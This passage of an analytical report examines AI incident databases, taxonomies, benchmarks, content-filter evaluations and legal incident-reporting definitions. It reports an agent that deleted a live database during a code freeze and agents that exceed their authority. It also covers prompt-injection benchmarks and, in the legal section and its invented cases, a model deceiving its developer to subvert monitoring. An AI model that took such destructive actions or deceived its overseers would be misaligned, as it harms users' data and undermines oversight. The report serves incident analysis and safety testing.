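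For severity, risk domain and cause, several language models agreed with the experts' consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

This is encouraging for a project that must code about 1,600 incidents, but the standard is low, especially for severity. The comparison also favours the models, because the researchers compared them with a consensus the experts reached after discussion, but compared each expert with the other's first attempt. An expert's first attempt would probably also agree better with the consensus than with the other expert's. The researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to revise them, although they plan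 to set aside separate incidents in future. The tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation.

Kappa suits schemes in which coders choose one label from a list. If they can choose as many as they like, the Jaccard index is a simpler measure. It divides the number of labels that both coders used by the number that at least one of them used. For example, two coders who each assign 12 labels to an incident and share 10 of them have used 14 different labels between them, so the index is 10/14, or 0.71.

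Bieringer and colleagues measured how well three of them agreed when applying their taxonomy of AI security incidents to five incidents. The mean Jaccard index was 0.71, with scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.78. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and also found it difficult to say whether an incident could affect other systems. They had helped to design the taxonomy, so outsiders might agree less. The Jaccard index also does not correct for chance agreement, so 0.71 is not comparable with a kappa of 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, around 0.55, but the models behind ChatGPT have changed greatly since the first version of the paper, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

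None of these measures tests whether the labels are true. Two coders who read the same mistaken article may agree perfectly.

### Coding from complete logs

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, offers a way to check whether coders agree much better when they can see everything that happened. It covers systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Its coders read execution traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) reproduces a caption according to which the taxonomy's figures on how common each mode is come from 1,642 traces.

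A language model can apply the categories to this many traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a later study that uses MAST, reports that in MAST's original validation the model's labels had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 against experts' labels. If both figures describe the same decisions, the model and the experts would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance, presumably because most of the 14 modes are absent from any given trace. The kappa is therefore the better guide, and it is good, but it doesn't measure how well the experts agree with each other.

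Later studies did measure agreement between human annotators. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories, trained three annotators on practice cases and obtained a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, of 0.62 for the main category. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step it began. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

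These scores are higher than the MIT experts' score for severity, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. They are still well short of perfect, even though the annotators had the full trace. One explanation, from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that annotators can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure because they differ on how the agents should have approached the task. The paper's benchmark therefore records the share of annotators who blamed each step, rather than forcing them to agree on one.

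Coders can thus be uncertain about how a system worked or about what it should have done. In the Facebook case, they don't know how the translation system worked, but its logs could settle the matter. In the traces, they know what every agent did but disagree about what it should have done. A clearer task specification might resolve that disagreement, but more logs won't. The "potential" mark in Goals, Methods, and Failures addresses the first kind of uncertainty but does little for the second.

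Complete logs don't guarantee complete coding either. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the MAST traces and added 780 others. A language model went through them step by step, looking for what the paper calls implicit failures. Two people checked a sample of 45 traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but they both found only 5 of these. If each person found 13 and they searched independently, a standard estimate of the total the model missed is 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34, which means both people would have missed about 13 of them too.

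Incident databases can't easily use this method to estimate how many events they miss, because their sources copy from one another and aren't random samples. Kumar and colleagues warn that the number of duplicates therefore doesn't indicate how many events nobody disclosed.

The main criticism of MAST is that its coverage is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes 65 types of failure, drawn from research papers and from problems that developers recorded on GitHub. By its mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers inspected 50 cases one by one, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, while the mapping had implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 cases, a kappa of about 0.32. The gap in coverage is probably real, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method used. MAST is still the more detailed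 taxonomy on coordination between agents, and it was built to diagnose runs rather than to catalogue every problem in maintaining the software.

Traces also leave out much of what incident databases are meant to record. A failed benchmark run has no injured party, no newspaper coverage and usually no one who relied on the result. The Replit agent's log might show which command deleted the database, but not how the loss affected the people who needed the data.

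### How 487 agent records became public

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues closed to new records on September 5, 2026, tries to record both the mechanism and the consequence. It has 184 records with realised harm, or 38%. That percentage depends mostly on how the events became public:

| Route of disclosure | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempt outside a test | 110 | 92 | 84% |
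| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: mostly flaws reported to vendors | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Researchers normally report a flaw hoping that nobody will exploit it, so these records rarely involve harm. An agent's own mistake may never become public unless it does some damage. If the registry had included another 199 responsible disclosures like the 199 it already had, the overall share of records involving harm would have fallen from 38% to 27%, even though no agent had become safer.

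A single publisher can visibly affect the share of records that involve realised harm. Most of the analysis concerns the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. One security research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involve realised harm. Excluding that website's records would raise the share to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

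The most tempting result concerns autonomy. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes agents dangerous. But the routes of disclosure also differ between these groups, as the number of records with realised harm out of the total in each cell shows:

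| Route | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |

More than half of the fully autonomous records come from the first two routes, compared with 7 of the 83 assistant records. Standardisation corrects for this by estimating what each group's share would be if all four had the same mix of routes. When Kumar and colleagues apply the mix in the whole catalogue, the steep rise disappears, and the shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

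The two series aren't directly comparable, however. The first covers the 336 records, while the standardised figures cover all 487, including 44 records on physical systems that don't use generative AI, nearly all of which involve realised harm. Applying the same mix of routes to the 336 records allows a fairer comparison. For fully autonomous agents, the calculation is

(110/487) × (17/17) + (92/487) × (13/16) + (199/487) × (1/20) + (86/487) × (1/6) ≈ 0.43.

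The corresponding figures for the other groups are 35% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents and 33% for semi-autonomous ones. The rise disappears here too, so the difference in subsets doesn't explain the disappearance. But the figure for approval-gated agents depends on two records. If the one attack in the wild had harmed no one, the figure would be 19%.

Autonomy may still make a difference. If fully autonomous agents do cause more accidents, those accidents enter the registry as safety failures and increase that route's share of the autonomous records. Standardisation then removes the increase that would reveal autonomy's effect. Kumar and colleagues make clear that standardisation is not a causal adjustment. Neither a steep rise in the unadjusted figures nor a flat trend in the standardised ones would show how much harm autonomy does.

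The autonomy label depends partly on the event. Coders assign the highest level of independent action the agent showed, regardless of what the vendor advertises. They coded the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several damaging commands without separate approval, but within a task a user had given it. The same product might be labeled "approval-gated" in another record if a person had to confirm the action.

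One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The curator marked 113 records as debatable on who or what acted. Under the current labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved realised harm, but that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are resolved.

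Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products and that this could have affected what they collected and how they coded it. Such a company might benefit if agents looked dangerous, though their main statistical argument is that readers shouldn't treat the paper's percentages as risks. The decisions about individual records should still be checked independently, and the planned process for corrections outside the company wasn't yet running when the catalogue closed.

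### Counts without exposure

The underlying problem is that a count of incidents mixes several quantities. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × harmful events per use × share of those events that the database records.

Recorded incidents can increase even when a type of agent becomes safer to use. If people use it ten times as much and each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, recorded incidents increase fivefold, provided the share of incidents recorded stays the same. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile as more of them are on the road.

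A type of failure can make up a smaller share of incidents even when the number of such failures rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that between 2021 and 2025, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. If robustness failures went from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, for example, their share would fall from 60% to 30%. Neither the share nor the count would show whether systems had become more robust, because people also used them more.

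*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, from public data and expert judgment, and using incident databases as a lower bound on harm. Treating them as a lower bound seems right for serious harms that many people suffer without publicity. The bound is less secure when a database accepts allegations, since some may be false.

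Even rough knowledge of exposure can help. If harm has increased while use has fallen, harm per use must have risen. If both have increased, as is more likely for a popular new product, analysts need to know which grew faster, because total harm can grow even as each use becomes safer.

Some uses of a database don't require exposure data. The registry's 92 safety failures show that agents can do damage without an attacker, which a benchmark such as InjecAgent, with its planted instructions, doesn't test. An engineer building a coding agent can use the Replit record alone to justify a test with a code freeze and a live database. To decide whether that test deserves more time than one for prompt injection, the engineer would also want to know how often agents work with live databases and how often they read untrusted text, but the registry has no data on either.

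## What happens when categories are reused or translated

A team that lacks the labels it needs can sometimes translate the ones it has, usually with a crosswalk. A crosswalk is a table or rule that pairs each category in one taxonomy with one or more categories in another, so the team doesn't have to reread the original reports.

The crudest use of a crosswalk is to convert totals. The invented company's agent lost data 50 times and disclosed data 50 times. If a coded sample shows that attackers cause 20% of data losses and 80% of disclosures, the company can convert its harm totals into 10 + 40 = 50 attacks. Suppose that a year later the harm totals are the same, but attackers cause 30 of the data losses and still cause 40 of the disclosures. There were 70 attacks, but the crosswalk still gives 50 because its percentages describe how harms and triggers went together in the year of the sample.

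### From the registry to the OWASP list

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by translating one record at a time. Their crosswalk attaches codes from the OWASP Agentic Top 10 to records in the Agent Incident Registry and requires a minimum of evidence for each code. "Unexpected Code Execution", for example, requires evidence that code or a command reached a place where it should not have been able to run. The rules use the registry's fields, and turn to titles and notes for anything the fields don't capture.

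Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code, averaging about two and a half each. A list of mechanisms inevitably produces such overlaps. For instance, a hostile plugin that plants instructions and then runs code meets the evidence rules for three codes. Multiple codes make it easier to find every case that involved a plugin, but the registry's totals can't be converted into OWASP totals because no rule divides a record between its codes. Keeping only the dominant code, which the registry lists first, would make the totals add up but would discard 513 of the 964 codes.

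*The AI risk repository* (2024), the review behind MIT's causal and domain taxonomies, found that many taxonomies of AI risk put comprehensiveness before exclusive categories, so one risk can fit several categories. MIT's own two taxonomies also overlap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the domain taxonomy's category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" could equally be a cause. Anyone who translates that category into a list of harms has to guess what harm the failure led to.

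A crosswalk can also merge cases that the original scheme kept apart. The OWASP code for rogue agents covers both agents that exceed their authority unprompted and agents that an attacker operates. The registry separates these, but someone who has only the OWASP code can't tell which trigger applied. The invented company needed that information to choose between input filtering and tighter permissions. A quick way to check any crosswalk is to translate a sample of records into the other scheme and back, then count how many return to their original category.

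Kumar and colleagues mark 36 records with no counterpart as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. This is much better than leaving the field blank, because readers can see that the list doesn't apply. But nearly all the registry's records on non-generative systems involve realised harm, so an analyst who works only with OWASP codes probably misses some of the most harmful incidents.

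The alternative is to extend the taxonomy, keeping the old categories and adding new ones for cases that don't fit. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, began with 8,356 generated risk scenarios, 222 workplace incidents and 11 documented agent failures. It matched each to the closest category in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, looked for themes among those without a match, and ended up with 15 categories and 44 subcategories. However, about 97% of the material was generated scenarios, so a new category could easily reflect imagined problems rather than ones that have occurred in a workplace.

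Labels derived from other labels cause a less visible problem, because they add no new evidence about the event and carry over any mistake in the fields they came from. In the registry's crosswalk, 175 records (39%) have OWASP codes assigned only by rules, while 271 keep at least one code that the curator had assigned earlier and 5 have an explicit override. Rules can also create patterns that aren't in the events themselves. If a rule gave every record with a malicious component the code for supply-chain vulnerabilities, a chart showing that the two occur together would only reflect the rule. Kumar and colleagues record where each code came from, and they recommend using the codes to find cases and check coverage rather than to estimate how common a mechanism is.

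### A benchmark compared with incidents

Checking coverage means translating a benchmark's test cases into the incident scheme and seeing which categories stay empty. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. All 1,054 cases place an attacker's instruction in a tool's response, so the trigger is always an attacker. The cases cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, which are the parts or types of system directly involved in an event. Enterprise assistants have 434 cases, browser agents 434 and coding agents 186. The nine surfaces without cases include consumer chatbots, memory stores and multi-agent systems.

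The number of surfaces depends heavily on how the categories are translated. InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program, which on a literal reading is a single surface, the agent framework. Kumar and colleagues instead sorted the benchmark's 17 user tools by the kind of product each would belong to, and left the agent framework out of the count. Each tool accounts for 62 cases, so the totals imply that they assigned seven tools to enterprise assistants, seven to browser agents and three to coding agents. Reassigning one tool would move 62 cases. Counts of one, three or four surfaces would all be defensible. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they made a choice, and the finding about attackers doesn't depend on it.

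By contrast, no attacker triggered the registry's 92 safety failures. In one of them, the Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. An agent could resist all of InjecAgent's attacks and still fail in this way.

The figure of 92 overstates the gap, though. The registry's other totals imply that 44 of these failures involved systems without generative AI, nearly all of them physical machines, and that in another 10 the agent wasn't the one that acted. A generative agent acted in the remaining 38, and 34 of those involved realised harm. These cases are still enough to show that such failures happen.

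InjecAgent tests injection, so it reasonably includes an attacker in every case. But a good score doesn't show that an agent is safe in general. Other benchmarks cover some of the failures it leaves out. ODCV-Bench, for example, involves no attacker, although it tests for deliberate rule-breaking rather than accidents.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for accidents by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the recovery options. For a database task, a designer could give the agent the same job with and without a freeze, with read-only and full access, and with and without a backup. The score should cover whether the data survived and whether the agent finished the permitted work.

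### Content filters and real conversations

Incidents can also serve as test cases themselves. Many companies put a content filter around a chatbot to catch harmful messages, and Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked how many documented failures such filters would have stopped. The researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, kept 68 conversations whose text was public, and wrote a corrected version of each. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on both sets. These are six of the results:

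| System | Failed conversations detected (of 68) | False alarms on corrected ones (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 |

The false alarms here are counts because the paper's "false positive rate" column gives the share of alarms that were false. LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, a false positive rate of 51%, but the paper prints 40%.

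The sample is small. The 95% intervals are roughly 6–22% for OpenAI's service, 37–60% for Azure's and 80–95% for GPT-4o. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between these three. The design of the test could explain much more of the differences than chance does.

The language models were prompted with RealHarm's ten hazard categories, which Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from the same incidents. One category, "Interaction Disconnect", includes a chatbot that ends the conversation while the customer still has questions. A filter for hate and violence isn't designed to flag that. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, such as a claim by Meta's BlenderBot that a Dutch politician was a terrorist, and a filter can't identify such a claim as false from the text alone. OpenAI's low score probably reflects this difference in purpose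 as much as a failure at the job its service was made for.

The language models also assessed each conversation as a whole, whereas OpenAI's and Azure's services checked one message at a time and could miss problems that emerge over several messages. But the scoring helped these services by counting a flag on any message in a failed conversation as a detection, even if the message was the user's rather than the chatbot's. In corrected conversations, it counted only flags on the chatbot's messages as false alarms.

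The comparison didn't vary the categories, the context and the model separately, so it can't show how much of the 41-point gap between Azure and GPT-4o comes from each. LangChain's evaluator also relies on a proprietary language model, but it judged single messages, apparently without RealHarm's categories. It still detected 47 of the 68 conversations, with 8 false alarms, so a language model may do better than most filters even without the added context and categories.

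More recent tests address parts of the question but don't repeat the comparison. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) measured how well models detected harmful social media videos with and without a taxonomy in the prompt. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 12.5% to 18.75%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about two percentage points on one set of videos and rose from 18% to 36% on another. No model exceeded 40%. In this setting, a list of categories usually made little difference. But as far as the published results indicate, these categories weren't drawn from the test videos the way RealHarm's were drawn from its conversations, so the advantage in RealHarm could well be larger.

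*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared specialised filters with general-purpose models in an independent benchmark of 33 systems. The best filter detected 94.9% of harmful requests and the best general-purpose model detected 93.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The filters were typically about five times as fast.

These results are very different from RealHarm's, but the test cases are too. Waibl and colleagues tested single requests and answers from a taxonomy of 11 harms, and excluded borderline content. They didn't check whether harmful answers were factually correct, because they don't regard this as a filter's job. Good filters seem to match language models on clear examples of the categories the filters were designed for. RealHarm's conversations often belong to other categories, which would explain why the filters there did so much worse. But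 the systems in BELLS-O are also newer, so the change in categories may not be the whole explanation.

Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. A company choosing a filter today shouldn't expect it to catch 12% or 90% of failures, especially since the language models in the study are now several generations old. The company could still use the 68 conversations to look for kinds of failure that its filter has no category for.

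### From incidents to new categories and tests

Some researchers use incidents to improve a taxonomy rather than to test a product. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) starts from an MIT taxonomy of mitigations, which are measures that reduce AI risks, and examines whether it covers what organisations do after a real incident. The MIT taxonomy sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories.

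The researchers gathered 9,705 news articles from three incident collections and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the responses described in them, which it found in 6,893 articles. The model then drafted new taxonomies from these responses, and the researchers compared the drafts by hand with MIT's taxonomy. They added nine subcategories, including restrictions on features, court interventions, financial compensation and incident investigation. GPT-5-mini then labelled the articles with the extended taxonomy, giving each up to five labels.

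Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67% increase in "the original subcategory coverage". This figure is based on how often the model assigned each label. It assigned new labels 9,629 times, which is 67% of the 14,365 times it assigned old ones. New labels therefore made up 40% of all assigned labels. The 67% is easy to mistake for the increase in the number of subcategories, which was 39%, from 23 to 32.

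Neither figure shows how well the taxonomy would fit new incidents, because the new subcategories came from the same articles that the model later labelled. RealHarm's categories gave GPT-4o a similar advantage. The news study also counts articles rather than incidents, so one scandal covered in a hundred articles could add a hundred labels for court interventions. Rewording the prompt changed each category's share by only 1–3%, so the results are stable, but a model could make the same mistake with every prompt.

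The new categories also change what "mitigation" means. MIT's taxonomy lists measures that an organisation could adopt to reduce risk. The extended version includes "Avoidance & Denial", for companies that reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred. A journalist or regulator may well want to know how often this happens, but a safety team is unlikely to consider it a remedy. Nor can a safety team choose to have a court intervene. The labels record what organisations did but not whether it worked, which is the question in the paper's title.

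In *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026), incident evidence added few categories but supplied the test cases. Kong first built a taxonomy from five guidelines by three organisations, including the American Psychological Association. Kong then found 90 relevant incidents in two incident databases, and most of them fitted the taxonomy's existing categories. Kong attributes this overlap to the databases' focus on extreme cases.

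The evaluation covers only education and uses 13 incidents in which a person interacted with an AI. The databases seldom reproduce what the person typed, so Kong gave a small language model the title and description of each incident and asked for five harmful prompts that a student had probably written. Kong then added 65 safe prompts to the resulting 65 unsafe ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, recognised only 48–51% of the unsafe prompts.

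That score shows that the filter covers these cases poorly, but it is weaker evidence about child safety. Of the 65 unsafe prompts, 37 concern cheating, because most of the 13 incidents did. All three versions missed a request for the answers to science questions before an exam. Meta trained Llama Guard on a taxonomy of general safety risks, so it may not have meant the filter to catch cheating. The prompts are also not fully independent, since the five variations on an incident share its peculiarities. Kong acknowledges the narrow scope and wants educators to help define what counts as unsafe.

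### Test priorities and incident counts

Incidents can reveal what tests have missed, but their frequency in one collection may be a poor guide to how many tests each type of failure needs, because the most common failure varies between collections. In RealHarm, model flaws caused 76% of the incidents, which suggests focusing on models. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and attributed only 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour or a technical failure. They attributed 779 (59%) to the way people deployed, governed or used the system, which suggests focusing on those practices rather than on models.

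Different rules about what to include explain much of this. RealHarm accepts only text conversations with a chatbot, where the failure is usually something the chatbot wrote. In one of the incidents involving children, pupils in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The app did what its users wanted, so Jiao and colleagues code the case as malicious use.

The coding rule also affects the results, because each incident gets only the failure mode closest to the harm, and flaws further back in the chain aren't counted. Two coders' agreement on failure modes had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, conventionally the minimum for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. The study also doesn't check whether the systems involved had passed any benchmark, so the first half of its title goes beyond its data.

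Suppose a designer divided 1,000 test prompts in proportion to how often each harm to an individual child appears in these incidents. Sexualised depictions would get about 259 prompts and compulsive use about 65. Anxiety would get none, because no incidents were coded as "Anxiety / distress". But the coders also used a separate label for emotional distress, so the zero may partly reflect overlapping categories. The counts also depend on what gets reported. A fake nude image that circulates at school can lead to a police report and a news story, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that anyone reports. Jiao and colleagues warn that the ranking doesn't show that sexualisation outweighs such slower harms.

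Even with perfect reporting, an incident database can miss rare failures. If a type of failure occurs once every ten years on average, a database covering three years has about a 74% chance of containing no example. Failures that aren't yet possible will be absent from any database. Waibl and colleagues include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in their taxonomy because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists them as a systemic risk. The team wrote or collected 100 requests on the subject, as many as for hate speech. A designer who followed incident counts would have had little reason to give it that much coverage.

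Benchmarks can also overlook future failures. Li and colleagues found that 26 of their 40 agent benchmarks give the agent only constrained tools. An agent may look safe on these benchmarks because it lacks the means to do damage, and then do harm when a company gives it wider access.

A single incident can be enough to justify a test, as with the Replit deletion. In one case from the study of children, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues argue that such a relationship can become harmful without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a filter that checks one message at a time could miss the danger. Li and colleagues found a related gap in benchmarks for agents, none of which systematically measures how safety declines over a long interaction.

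### Five checks before reuse

A team that wants to turn the Replit deletion into a test should check the unit, trigger, evidence, exposure and version.

The registry counts events, while a benchmark counts test cases. The team could write 50 variations on the database task and learn a lot about its own agent. But the variations would still represent one incident, and if they made up half of a new benchmark, the overall score would mostly measure how agents handle databases.

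When a category is translated into a test, the trigger has to stay the same. Here, the agent needs an ordinary job to do and an opportunity to do it destructively. If the team's software was written for prompt injection and they use it to plant an instruction telling the agent to delete the data, they would be testing something else.

The evidence comes from published accounts, which may be wrong or incomplete. The registry has no data on the agent's access to tools, so the team will have to invent its test agent's permissions. It should document that choice, because an agent with read-only access would pass without showing any restraint.

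Exposure determines how far the team can generalise from the result. If the agent deletes data in 2 of 100 runs, the team can't estimate how many deletions to expect in a year without knowing how often its customers let the agent work on live databases. An improvement in the test score may not carry over to real use either. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that halving a chatbot's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

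The versions of the taxonomy, the data and the product all matter. The OWASP list behind the registry's codes dates from December 2025, and a later edition could define the same code differently. Kumar and colleagues review the live registry weekly and correct records in place, so it may no longer match the data in their paper. They never reuse an identifier, and if they merge two records, the old identifier still leads to the new one. The team can therefore cite AIR-2025-0061 and the date it read the record. Replit has presumably changed its agent since July 2025, so the original report could still be right even if the current version leaves the database alone.

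## How legal definitions decide which failures are reported

If an event fits a legal category such as "serious incident", someone must report it to an authority by a deadline; otherwise, no report is required. The party with this duty is usually the first to decide whether the event qualifies, often before anyone has found the cause. A company may have two days to do this, whereas a team turning the Replit deletion into a test can take weeks to decide what kind of failure it was.

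Some useful research categories make poor reporting triggers because they can take too long to apply. An annotator for Goals, Methods, and Failures can mark a cause as "potential" and upgrade it a year later, but staff facing a reporting deadline can't wait that long. "Death of a person" works well as a trigger because staff can usually recognise it on the first day, while "distributional bias" would work badly because finding it may take months of analysis.

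### Four definitions and their deadlines

The OECD's definition covers the widest range of harm. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. In the wording that techUK reproduces, a "serious AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. These definitions do not oblige anyone to report. Perset and Aranda offer common terms but leave each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards it addresses.

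The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" closely resembles the OECD's. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

The OECD definition requires a rights violation to be serious, whereas the EU definition doesn't. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. This limit is sensible, but a court might not accept it because it appears only in the draft guidance and not in the definition.

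California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
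- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. Stealing a model's weights, for example, doesn't by itself meet the first definition, however dangerous the model may be in the thieves' hands.

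New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the amended Act uses California's definition instead. Its reporting deadline differs from California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred.

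| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Nobody has a duty | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
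| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours, from 2027 |

The EU deadlines are outer limits. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must normally report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

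### Whether the EU duties apply yet

The two EU duties started at different times. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change that date, because it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

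Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the first section of Chapter III determines which systems are high-risk. Its rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the first of those dates, it is hard to see how any system could formally be high-risk.

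An amended transitional rule, Article 111(2), supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed date, the Act generally applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design afterwards. This covers every high-risk system in use in October 2026. The most plausible reading is therefore that Article 73 has formally applied since August but binds nobody until December 2027, although no provision of the Omnibus states this directly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

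The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and still listed the guidance as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal. No final version appears to have been published by early October 2026.

The duty for general-purpose models already applies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office's enforcement powers over providers of these models began on August 2, 2026, and it made its first formal requests for information on August 29. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so model providers need another source for what they must report. Commitment 9 of a voluntary code of practice provides one. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious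 cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms in the Act's definition.

### Three invented cases

Applying the definitions to the same events is the easiest way to see how much they differ. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database and nobody is hurt, a model deceives its developer during internal use in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and a public benefits system wrongly refuses thousands of claims. A question mark shows a doubtful reading.

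| Case | OECD term | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Incident, if the customer suffers a real loss (?) | Probably not reportable under Article 73. The model's provider may owe the AI Office a report (?) | Not reportable |
| Deceived developer | Hazard, probably a serious one | Probably not reportable, because no listed harm has occurred (?) | Reportable if the model subverted controls or monitoring: within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
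| Refused benefits | Incident, probably a serious one | Reportable to a national authority within 15 days if the refusals infringe fundamental rights on a large scale (?), once the high-risk rules apply | Not reportable |

The OECD has a word for all three. Each of the binding definitions clearly covers at most one, and it isn't the same one.

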